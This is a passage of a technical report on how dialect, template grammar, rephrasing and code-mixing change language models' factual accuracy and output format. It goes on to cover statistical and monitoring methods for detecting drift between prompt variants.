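No overlap figure marks a clear boundary, partly because overlap depends on the subject. In the exam questions, Saudi was the closest dialect to Standard Arabic, but an earlier study of travel phrases found it much further away. Altakrori and colleagues suggest that technical text explains the difference. Their translators were also told to keep standard terms where these sounded natural, so everyday messages probably differ more from Standard Arabic.

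The boundary also depends on the model, since a dialect that hardly affected GPT-4o lowered a smaller model's score by ten points. Where a dialect lowers a model's score that much, it makes sense to test it as a separate language. For example, to measure the effect of typing errors for Moroccan users, researchers should compare misspelt Moroccan Arabic with correctly written Moroccan Arabic rather than with Standard Arabic.

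## Does rephrasing a question change which facts a model recalls?

Rephrasing can change whether a model answers a factual question correctly, but many multilingual tests exaggerate the effect because they use sentences that no native speaker would write. When researchers translated whole sentences instead of filling in templates, a small model's score rose by an average of 8 points across nine languages. But in models with 70 billion parameters or more, most of the measured gap between English and Spanish remained after a correction for wording.

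### How researchers test factual recall

Researchers usually store a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Albert Einstein", "place of death" and "Princeton". They can then word it in several ways and in several languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) used 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 in 12 languages for *PolyFact*.

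Some studies compare the probability a model assigns to the correct ending of a sentence with the probabilities it assigns to several wrong ones. The result depends on which wrong endings are used. A model might pick an Iranian city as the birthplace of somebody with a Persian name without knowing anything about the person, so a fair test includes other Iranian cities among the wrong endings.

Other studies let the model write its own answer. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sorts these answers into refusals, irrelevant text, wrong facts, correct facts with flaws such as extra text or the wrong language, and correct facts without flaws.

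Three measures are common:

- **Accuracy** is the share of answers that are correct.
- **Consistency across phrasings** is the share of facts for which the model gives the same answer to every phrasing in one language.
- **Consistency across languages** is the share of facts for which it gives the same answer in different languages.

Here are two invented models answering a question about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

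| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ¿Cuál es la capital de Australia? | Sídney | Canberra |
| ¿Qué ciudad es la capital australiana? | Sídney | Sídney |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | Canberra |

Model A gives the same wrong answer every time. Model B gives two correct answers, but its answers to the Spanish phrasings differ. Whether its Spanish and English answers match depends on which Spanish phrasing is used. Researchers who test only one phrasing per language can therefore mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of language.

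Consistency also rises with accuracy. A model that gets 90% of facts right in each of two languages must get at least 80% of the facts right in both, but a model that gets 40% right in each may have no correct answers in common. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy in each language.

Some studies use a one-way measure. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) calculates the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model still judges correctly after translation:

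consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

If a model is right on 80 claims in English and on 60 of those in Polish, its score is 0.75. Claims it gets right only in Polish don't count.

All of these measures assume that the phrasings mean the same thing. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generates English paraphrases and uses a language model to reject any that add a condition or change a name, date or number. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) stopped at ten automatic paraphrases per English prompt because their quality declined as the number grew.

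### Templates that break the grammar

An easy way to build a test in many languages is to translate a template such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]" once and insert names from a database. This works in English because names keep their form, but in Russian, names take case endings. "The capital of France" is "столица Франции" (stolitsa Frantsii), but a template that inserts the dictionary form produces "столица Франция" (stolitsa Frantsiya), which reads like "capital France".

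MLAMA, a widely used test in 53 languages, works this way. Semenov and Sennrich (2025) describe further errors in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*. The Russian template for "was born" always uses the masculine verb, even for women such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. The Czech template for "capital" uses "kapitál", which means money for investment, instead of "hlavní město" (capital city). *Fair Fact-Checking* still used such templates, testing Polish with phrases like "z Bułgaria" (with Bulgaria) where the grammar requires "z Bułgarią", and lists this as a limitation.

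Semenov and Sennrich measured how much these errors matter for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They expressed the same facts with the MLAMA template, with Google Translate's version of the whole English sentence, and, for the four Slavic languages, with a translation by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini had to use the names from the database but could add the right endings. Llama 2 then ranked the correct answer against up to 50 wrong ones. The table shows how often it ranked the correct answer first.

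| Language | Template | GPT-4o mini | Google Translate | Change with Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 54.5% | 58.6% | +7.4 |
| Czech | 57.9% | 61.5% | 67.0% | +9.1 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 49.2% | 52.5% | +3.7 |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | −0.3 |
| Spanish | 72.5% | – | 72.5% | 0.0 |
| Danish | 56.8% | – | 64.0% | +7.2 |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | – | 76.5% | +17.8 |
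| Indonesian | 54.7% | – | 78.6% | +23.9 |
| Chinese | 2.0% | – | 5.9% | +3.9 |

The scores can't be compared between languages because each language's test uses a different set of facts. For the same reason, the study can't show how much of the usual gap between English and other languages comes from bad templates.

### How much of the gain comes from grammar?

Correct word forms probably account for less than half of the gain in recall. The two largest gains are in Vietnamese and Indonesian, whose words hardly change their form, and Semenov and Sennrich attribute them mainly to better translations of the relation. In Czech, the share of capitals that the model recalled rose from 52% to 89% with Google Translate, which replaced "kapitál" with the right word. In Chinese, most of the gain came from keeping foreign names in Latin letters, alone or in brackets after the Chinese version.

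Google Translate also added information. For example, it might specify that "The Pianist" is a film, which makes the question easier as well as more fluent. GPT-4o mini had less freedom to add information, and its versions raised scores in the Slavic languages by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 5.0 for Google Translate.

The most direct test of grammar used sentences about where women were born or died. The templates never used the feminine verb, while GPT-4o mini's translations used it at least 93% of the time. With the translations, accuracy rose from 37% to 45% in Russian, from 38% to 47% in Czech and from 31% to 36% in Ukrainian, but fell from 55% to 48% in Croatian. The percentages are consistent with samples of 150 women in Russian and only 33 in Croatian, so chance could explain some of these changes.

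Templates can also penalise a correct answer. The original MLAMA accepts only the dictionary form of a name, even when the grammar requires an ending. In those cases, Llama 2 ranked the form with the ending between 6 and 9 places higher, on average, than the dictionary form. A test that accepts only the dictionary form would therefore underestimate how many facts the model recalls. Semenov and Sennrich accepted both forms.

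### Several natural phrasings in one language

The errors disappear if native speakers write the sentences. For *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a native speaker of Persian wrote five sentences for each of 20 relations, covering 500 facts. The study tested seven models of 572 million parameters, most of them trained first on English and then on Persian. Each model chose between the correct answer and four wrong ones. Accuracy varied by at most 5.2 points between the five phrasings.

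That effect is modest and smaller than the gain from replacing templates in five of the nine languages above. But it is a change in averages, and individual answers may have changed more often, as they did in the English tests by Hua and colleagues. The Persian models are also tiny, so the result may not hold for larger models or other languages.

Earlier work on this question measured models' confidence instead of their answers. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) trained a small program that uses the internal activity of early Falcon and Mistral models to estimate the model's confidence that a statement is true. Across about eight English paraphrases of each statement, the estimate hardly changed for many facts but varied widely for others. They also translated the statements into French and Polish. In the larger models, confidence in the same facts correlated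 strongly between languages (above 0.7), though the differences were still statistically significant.

### Separating knowledge from wording

If a model does worse in Spanish than in English, it may know less in Spanish, or the test may be less suited to Spanish. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by training two models, one only on English text and the other only on a machine translation of that text into Spanish. They also gave each language a tokenizer that split its text equally efficiently. Since both models had seen the same facts, any difference in their scores should come mostly from the test. The translation was good but not perfect, so the models may still differ slightly in what they know.

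The models answered multiple-choice questions in school science. The test program put a cue word before each question and answer and then compared the probabilities of the options. Many test programs use the English cues "Question:" and "Answer:" even when everything else is in Spanish. Replacing them with "Pregunta:" and "Respuesta:" narrowed the gap from 5.3 to 4.0 points. These are the results for models with a billion parameters:

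| How the researchers ran the test | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English cue words | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Cue words in the model's own language | 71.6% | 67.6% | 4.0 |
| The same, plus five worked examples | 72.3% | 70.6% | 1.8 |
| The same, plus several wordings of each option | 70.4% | 70.7% | −0.3 |

(The third gap differs from the scores by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Two Spanish words removed a quarter of the apparent gap. The English cue made the first token of a Spanish answer less probable but barely affected the later tokens.

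The last row shows the method that Janeiro and colleagues propose, *ParaEval*. A language model writes up to five alternative wordings of every option, right and wrong. The program then scores each option by its most probable wording:

score of an option = max over its wordings of log P(wording | question)

One Spanish question asks about a relationship between species, and the correct answer is that it is cooperative. The table gives each option's log probability, and values closer to zero mean the option is more probable.

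| Original option | Score | Best wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| La relación es cooperativa (correct) | −22.2 | Cooperativa | −9.2 |
| La relación es parasitaria | −16.5 | Parasitaria | −10.8 |
| La relación es depredadora | −19.6 | Depredadora | −13.1 |
| La relación es competitiva | −21.1 | Competitiva | −13.9 |

The model chose "parasitaria" with the original wording but chose correctly with single words. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason for a model to give paraphrases similar probabilities. A large difference in probability between two wordings is therefore not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when a test treats the probability of one wording as a measure of knowledge.

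Rewording can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. On another question, the model correctly chose "la dirección del movimiento" (the direction of the motion) until a long wrong option was reworded as "distancia recorrida" (distance travelled). In Spanish, 126 answers changed from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong, about a tenth of the questions. The average hardly changed.

A second experiment shows that such gaps can also appear between two English models. Janeiro and colleagues translated the English training text into Spanish and back, then trained another English model on the result. This model scored 2.3 points lower than the standard one on the original English science questions, but the difference was 0.1 points with ParaEval.

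### What the correction leaves in place

The near-zero gap between the Spanish and English models depends on the scoring. With an adjustment for the length of each option, the gap starts at 5.9 points and falls to 2.5 after all the changes. ParaEval also credits a model for recognising an answer in the wording that favours the model most. When the researchers averaged over all the wordings instead, the gap on science questions was 4 to 6 points at all three model sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). So the Spanish models could recognise about as many facts as the English ones, but depended more on the wording.

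Janeiro and colleagues tested four larger open models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. On harder science questions and a sentence-completion test, these models scored 3.0 to 7.3 points higher in English than in Spanish. ParaEval reduced the gaps by 14–32%, so most of the difference remained. Using more alternative wordings helped further on the science questions, where the gap fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron 3 120B. Unlike the matched models, these had not learned from the same text in both languages, so part of the remaining gap could be a real difference in knowledge.

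When the smaller models wrote their own answers, rigid scoring had an effect similar to that of fixed options. On the trivia questions, the 8-billion-parameter English model led by 6.1 points under exact matching. Adding native cue words, worked examples and more accepted answers cut the lead to 2.2 points.

ParaEval concerns the wording of the answers and leaves the question unchanged, so it can't show whether a Spanish speaker would get a different fact by rephrasing the question.

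### Questions that mix two languages

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) varied the question by using code-mixed versions of SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult questions with short factual answers. Language models had written these versions for an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026). Ten open models, including Qwen3.6-35B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 955 questions that mixed English with one of nine languages, among them Korean, Hindi, Spanish and Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra.

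The examples below are in Korean, while the scores are averages over all the languages and models.

| Form | Example | Mean score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| English | Who wrote Pride and Prejudice? | 14.8 |
| English grammar with words from the other language | Who wrote 오만과 편견? | 11.3 |
| The other language's grammar with English words | 누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요? | 8.7 |
| Entirely in the other language | 누가 오만과 편견을 썼나요? | 6.7 |

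The models lost about a quarter of their English score when the question kept English grammar, two fifths when it used the other language's grammar with English words, and more than half when it was entirely in the other language. The order is the same as in *IndicKLAR*, but three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, did better on questions entirely in the other language than on those that combined its grammar with English words.

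The difference between the two mixed forms may have causes other than grammar. The questions with English grammar also contained more English, about 59% of their tokens compared with 40%. The language of the names may matter too, as it did in *IndicKLAR*.

The score could exaggerate the drop. It measures how many words a reply shares with an English reference answer. "Jane Austen" scores 100, and "It was Jane Austen" scores 67 because half of its words are not in the reference. The same name in Korean letters scores zero. If models reply at greater length or in the user's language when the question contains less English, part of the drop comes from the format of their replies.

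### How much of the change would users notice?

The share that comes from unnatural prompts depends on the test:

| Measured failure or gap | Share that fairer wording removed |
|---|---|
| Facts that Llama 2 missed with templates, average of nine languages | About 17% |
| English–Spanish gap in matched models with a billion parameters | All of it, or 58% with the length adjustment |
| English–Spanish gap in models of 70 to 120 billion parameters | 14–32%, or up to 57% with more wordings |

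The first figure probably overstates the harm done by bad grammar, because Google Translate also clarified some questions. The other two figures include the benefit of choosing the best wording for each option, which no user does.

Someone who asks a question in fluent Russian avoids the damage from broken templates, but software may not. A travel app that inserts "Франция" into a fixed Russian prompt produces the same error as MLAMA. Its developers can avoid this by storing the inflected forms or by wording the prompt so that the name stays in its dictionary form.

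For users who write grammatically, the remaining effects are harder to measure. The Persian study suggests a change of a few points between natural phrasings, and the mixed questions suggest a larger loss when the question, especially its names, is not in English. Users can reduce the risk by adding details, as Google Translate sometimes did, such as the word "film" before a title or the original spelling of a foreign name in brackets.

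## How can drift between variants be detected?

The most dependable method is to give a model the same questions in two variants, run each prompt several times, and compare the results question by question. Comparing only averages can miss drift, because an average can stay almost the same while a quarter of the answers change. In a running system, where nobody knows the right answers, developers have to rely on indirect signals, each of which misses some failures.

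### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether casual prompts do worse than formal ones in Spanish and Hindi. The test has six steps:

1. Choose several hundred questions with one clear answer each, and use the same questions in both languages.
2. Have native speakers write a formal and a casual variant of every question.
3. Check that the two variants ask for the same thing.
4. Run every prompt several times.
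5. Score format and content separately.
6. Compare the results question by question.

The variants should differ only in the feature being tested. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), they must share the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Alternating between formal and casual prompts during the runs also helps. If all the formal prompts ran on Monday and the casual ones on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model would look like an effect of tone.

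In step 5, the developer compares the variants separately on whether each output matches the schema and whether lenient scoring finds the correct answer.

### Why rerun the unchanged prompt?

Without rerunning the same prompt, nobody can tell how many flips between pass and fail the wording caused. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, happened to run one model twice on the same 980 tasks under identical conditions, at temperature 0. The result flipped on 113 tasks, or 11.5%. At that rate, a 400-item test would show about 46 flips even if both variants were the same prompt.

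Answers to short factual questions probably change less often than answers to long programming tasks, but the rate depends on the model, the task and the provider, so the developer has to measure it.

Here are invented results for two questions, each with five runs per variant:

| Question | Formal, correct runs | Casual, correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Population of Seville | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Capital of Australia | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

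If each prompt were run only once, the answers to both questions could change from right to wrong. The repeated runs suggest that casual wording makes the model less accurate on the Seville question, while its answers to the Australia question vary from run to run regardless of wording.

Studies that run each prompt only once can't separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompts, therefore treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper limit. Variation between runs can be much larger than the prompt's effect. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 4% of the variation in how much the models produced, while repeating the same prompt explained 34%. Improving the parser doesn't remove the need for reruns. *ReasonBENCH*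 (2025) found that better prompts and parsers raised average scores but left the variation between runs unchanged.

The comparison should use scored results, because the raw text varies much more. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran English prompts 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of different replies by the number of runs:

| Model and temperature | Same prompt repeated | Reworded prompt |
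|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini, 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Rewording the prompt clearly added variation at temperature 0, but at 0.7 nearly every reply was new, so this measure could no longer detect an effect of wording. A new reply can also be just as good. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of a program per experiment at temperature 0, and all worked.

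### McNemar's test

If 400 questions produce a few more errors in the casual variant than in the formal one, *McNemar's test* can help judge whether the difference is more than chance. The test uses only the questions whose result changed between variants, because those answered correctly in both or incorrectly in both contain no information about which variant is better.

If the variants are equally good, a flip is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The same is true of random flips between runs, so they add noise to the comparison without favouring either variant. The test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

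In two invented experiments with 400 items each, the casual variant costs the model 14 correct answers:

| | Few flips | Many flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right when formal, wrong when casual | 22 | 64 |
| Wrong when formal, right when casual | 8 | 50 |
| No change | 370 | 286 |
| Net loss | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Exact p-value | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the loss | 0.8 to 6.2 points | −1.7 to 8.7 points |

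For the experiment with few flips, the calculation is

p = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 30 tosses) = 2 × 0.0081 = 0.016

The factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. If the variants were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 2% of experiments, so this is reasonable evidence of drift. For the experiment with many flips, the probability of 50 or fewer heads in 114 tosses is 0.11, which gives a p-value of 0.22. With 114 answers changing, a loss of 14 could easily be due to chance.

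But a user is far more likely to notice a difference in the experiment with many flips, where more than a quarter of the results changed. The average doesn't show this because most of the changes cancel out, and McNemar's test doesn't detect it because it measures only the imbalance between flips in each direction. Rerunning the formal prompt helps show how much of the change is due to wording. If the reruns also produce about 110 flips, the casual wording has probably done little. If they produce only 20, the wording is changing many individual answers, though not in a consistent direction.

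*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models for Yiddish, uses the exact test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation, in which b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

This gives p-values of 0.018 and 0.22 for the two experiments. Some programs leave out the "− 1", which lowers them to 0.011 and 0.19.

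With five runs per prompt, the developer can calculate each question's share of correct runs under each variant and compare the shares. Entering 400 questions as 2,000 pairs would be a mistake, because five runs of one question are not five separate questions. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, offers a *permutation test* for this comparison. The test repeatedly flips the signs of the questions' differences between variants at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one.

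### How many items and comparisons?

A test with 400 items is too small to detect many of the effects in this field. With heavier misspellings in French, for example, Qwen3 8B went from right to wrong on 3.4% of questions and from wrong to right on 1.6%. In a test of 400 questions, about 14 answers would become wrong and 6 would become right, giving a p-value of 0.12. With 2,000 questions and the same percentages, the p-value would be below 0.001.

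Testing many variants creates the opposite problem, false positives. Four variants in each of five languages make 20 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and no variant has any effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. The *Holm correction* guards against this. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The example's p-value of 0.016 would fail even if it were the smallest of the 20, because the limit is 0.0025. A split of 24 to 6 would pass. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, applied this correction to 36 comparisons per benchmark.

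To test whether variation has a different effect in Hindi than in English, the developer can subtract the English loss from the Hindi loss for each question and average the differences. The developer can then estimate the margin of error for that average by repeatedly sampling the questions at random, with replacement.

### Does the variant still mean the same?

These comparisons assume that the variants ask for the same thing, and even human translation doesn't guarantee that. In *MGSM*, a set of human-translated school math problems, one English problem says that "every second glass" costs 60% of the price. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) points out that the German version says "jedes weitere Glas", meaning each additional glass. For 16 glasses at $5, the English wording gives $64 and the German $50. A model that solved the German problem correctly would be marked wrong by the answer key,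 and the result would look like a language effect.

Some checks are mechanical. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) had a model paraphrase mathematics problems and rejected any paraphrase whose numbers differed from the original. This check is easy to run and works in any language, but the German glasses example would pass it. Format rules need a separate check. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) had people confirm that each constraint still made sense in the target language.

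**Similarity scores** are another common check. Software converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. The scores can stay high even when one word reverses the meaning. For example, "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as highly similar (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*).

One study checked for drift using *entailment*, which means that one text follows from another. "The patient has severe chest pain" entails "the patient has chest pain", but not the other way round, because the second sentence leaves out "severe". Two texts that entail each other should mean the same. GPT-4o mini wrote ten variants of each of 200 English medical questions, and three small classifiers estimated the probability that each variant entailed the original and that the original entailed the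 variant. A variant passed if at least two classifiers gave a probability of entailment of 0.85 or more in both directions and a low probability of contradiction.

| Stage | Variants |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o mini | 2,000 |
| Passed the entailment check | 1,776 |
| Accepted by two language models as judges | 1,753 |
| Accepted by a clinician | 1,761 |

The clinician reviewed all 1,776 variants and restored eight that the judges had rejected. Fewer than 1% of the variants that passed the entailment check had changed the meaning, a good result for an automatic filter. But nobody reviewed the 224 variants that the check removed. Some may have kept the meaning in very different words, and those are the variants most likely to change a model's answer.

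Alkaeed and colleagues then tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, reading the probability of each answer option directly to rule out chance. Between 7% and 17% of the variants changed the answer, depending on the model and question set. On 15–37% of the questions, the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others. Compressing a model to save memory sometimes made it less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions with mixed results in one set rose from 12% to 20%. Developers should therefore test the exact version they plan to use.

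The classifiers were trained on English text, so a test in Hindi would need different ones. An entailment check might also reject a variant for its misspellings even though the meaning is intact, since typing errors noticeably lowered some models' accuracy at judging entailment in French.

Native speakers find problems that automatic checks miss, especially in smaller languages. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase 300 English sentences and translate the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. All of them had to pass a similarity filter, and native speakers then judged whether each one kept the meaning and sounded natural.

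| Language | Accepted without changes |
|---|---|
| English | 96.0% |
| Russian | 90.7% |
| Serbian | 70.7% |

Most corrections changed only one to three words, and some concerned style rather than meaning. But without them, the Serbian variants would have been worse than the English ones, and researchers could have mistaken that difference in quality for greater sensitivity to wording in Serbian. The two validators for each language also disagreed more often in Serbian than in Russian or English, so one native speaker may not be enough to check the variants.

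### When the judge is sensitive too

A model used as a judge can be sensitive to the wording of its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, judge the same replies under five wordings of the instructions. They measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

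| Who judged, and with what instructions | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Models, same wording five times | 0.89 |
| People, different wordings | 0.80 |
| Models, different wordings | 0.40 |

The 0.40 figure is the average in the detailed results, but the paper's text gives 0.24 and doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, each judge's verdicts were much less consistent when the wording changed.

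Some of that disagreement may be legitimate. For example, one original instruction was to judge whether a reply is "understandable", but the reworded criterion was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. Human raters scored the instructions 76 out of 100 for equivalence. Similarity scores would not have revealed a problem, because they averaged 0.93 and had almost no relation to how well the verdicts agreed.

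Judging facts was more stable than judging style, but how stable depended on the model acting as judge. When judges compared an answer with a reference, kappa was 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL. On one set of factual questions, rewording the judge's instructions moved GPT-4o between first and third place among the four models evaluated.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. Its judge's self-agreement was 0.90–0.95 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.68–0.72 after a rewording. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping their definitions, lowered agreement to 0.55–0.57.

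A developer who uses a judge should therefore finalize its instructions before the test and use them unchanged for all variants. The judge should also be given one standard version of the question. If it gets the user's casual message with some replies and the formal one with others, the tone might affect the verdict as well as the reply.

Subasic and colleagues suggest using several prompt wordings and accepting a verdict only when more than half of them produce it. On one set of conversations, this gave a correlation with human scores of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a simple average. But the method leaves out replies with no majority verdict. When the researchers kept those replies and used the average for them, the correlation was 0.51, so the improvement came from dropping the difficult cases.

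Changing the language adds another source of error when a model judges the replies. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent judge across languages, with a kappa of at most 0.54. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) describes a way to test a judge before relying on it. The researcher gives the judge the same replies in English and in translation, counts how often the verdict changes, and applies McNemar's test to the changes. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that most relied on a single judge and that researchers tended to trust judges too much. For questions with short, fixed answers, using a program to check replies against a good list of accepted answers avoids the problem.

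### Finding the stage at which a tool call fails

When casual requests for tool calls fail more often, a developer also needs to know which part of the call goes wrong. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) checks each call in a fixed order, as Chauhan and colleagues do. It first checks whether there is a call at all, then its format, the choice of tool, the arguments and the result. The program then looks for an earlier mistake that caused the visible error. For example, if a model picks a search tool when the customer wants to place an order, that choice also makes the arguments wrong.

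The same method can compare two variants. These are invented results for 400 requests:

| First failed check | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong tool | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong value | 30 | 27 |
| All failures | 40 | 54 |

The casual requests mainly cause the model to choose the wrong tool. Fewer calls got far enough for the program to check their values, so the small drop in wrong values doesn't mean that the model fills them in better.

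Zheng and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models succeeded 98% of the time on undisturbed tasks. Their success rate fell to 77% when the researchers made the user's request indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory, and to 46% when they damaged the data that the tool returned. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 90% of the failures with altered requests. Indirect phrasing is the closest of these changes to surface variation. None of the changes involves spelling, dialect or another language, so the results provide little evidence about those.

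To test whether the diagnosis was useful, the researchers tried two remedies on GPT-5.4 mini, with 30 tasks each. For altered requests, where the problem was choosing the tool, the model succeeded on 21 tasks both with and without instructions to reason step by step about the arguments. When the researchers had disguised the tools' names, adding clear alternative names raised the number of successes from 21 to 30. This is unsurprising, since the new names restored the information that the disguise had removed. The failed remedy is more informative, because someone who saw only wrong arguments might well have tried it.

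### Monitoring without known answers

Once a system is running, users send messages that nobody has scored. Several signals can still reveal a change:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate in each language | Code fences, truncated replies, added text | Wrong keys and wrong facts |
| Schema validation | Translated keys, wrong types, values outside a fixed list | Wrong values that the schema permits |
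| Language identification on keys and values | Text in an unexpected language | Wrong facts in the right language |
| Comparison with a paraphrase | Answers that depend on wording | The same wrong answer to both |
| Probability of the answer | Messages that make the model less certain | Confident errors |

The parse rate should be measured separately for each language. Suppose a service receives 9,800 requests in Spanish and 200 in Basque each day, and 99% of outputs parse in both languages. If the Basque rate drops to 60%, the overall rate only falls to 98.2%. The measurement should also count only first attempts, because many systems retry automatically after a failure and record only the final success.

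Language identification works better on sentences than on the short values in a typical JSON object. "Paris" could be English, French or German, and software that expects Hindi in its native script may misidentify romanised Hindi. A rule based on the share of English words can also give false alarms on code-mixed text, as the Register Defection Rate did. The check makes most sense for longer text fields, and it requires a schema that states which language each field should use.

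The system can detect drift by sending a small sample of messages to the model again in different words and comparing the answers. It should also resend some messages unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, show why agreement does not prove accuracy. They gave 34 models six wordings of each English question and found that, on average, 15–30% of the questions received more than one answer. But four of the weakest models had identical scores of about 25% on every test, as they would if they always chose the same option number.

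A drop in answer probability can understate the loss of accuracy outside English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models and found that their confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy when the language changed. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language helps, but it requires labelled examples and means accepting fewer answers automatically. To keep 95% of the accepted answers correct, the share accepted had to fall from 85% in English to 60% in Tamil. Drift caused by rewording is no easier to detect from confidence. In the medical study by Alkaeed and colleagues, models that often changed their answers did not reliably show large changes in confidence.

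Probabilities may be more useful for groups of messages than for single replies. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained a small program to estimate accuracy from how uncertain a model was at each token. After training on two sets of mathematics questions, it estimated accuracy on eight other sets with an average error of 3 to 15 points, depending on the model. A developer could apply it to all romanised Hindi messages, for example, though the researchers did not test different languages. Errors that large would hide most of the accuracy losses from French misspellings, which were 4 points or less, unless the program erred equally for clean and misspelt messages.

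People can also label a small random sample of replies. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines such a sample with labels from another model, and in its tests this shortened the time before an alarm. The method worked better when the labelling model was more accurate, so it may help less in languages where such models are weak.

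If any of these signals changes, the cause may be the provider rather than the users. A developer can check by regularly sending a few fixed prompts, since new spelling or slang can't explain a change in the replies to them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities of the first token in such replies over time. The method can detect a single step of additional training and revealed dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of commercial services.

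## What reduces the effect of surface variation?

Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema, can keep a reply in the required format however the user writes. No method can keep the facts correct in the same way. Adding an English translation, training the model further and correcting its probabilities have all raised accuracy in some tests, but mostly with small models.

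| Method | Extra cost | Languages tested | What it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Very little | English | Format |
| Reasoning freely, then formatting the answer | About twice the tokens | English | Format and accuracy |
| Changing the field names | Almost none | English | Accuracy, but it can also lower it |
| Checking the reply and retrying | Another call after each failure | English | Format |
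| Batch calibration | Very little | English | Accuracy and consistency on fixed labels |
| Averaging over several prompt layouts | One run per layout | English | Consistency, with some loss of accuracy |
| Training on varied prompts | One round of training | English | Accuracy, and sometimes consistency |
| Telling the model whose perspective to take | One sentence | German, Spanish, Bulgarian | Consistency between languages |
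| Steering the model's internal activity | Access to the model and much tuning | German, Spanish, Bulgarian | Consistency between languages |
| Adding English when the model is unsure | Up to 2.4 times the computing, plus translation | Nine, including English | Accuracy |
| Training on misspelt text | One round of training | German, Italian, Arabic | Accuracy in dialects |

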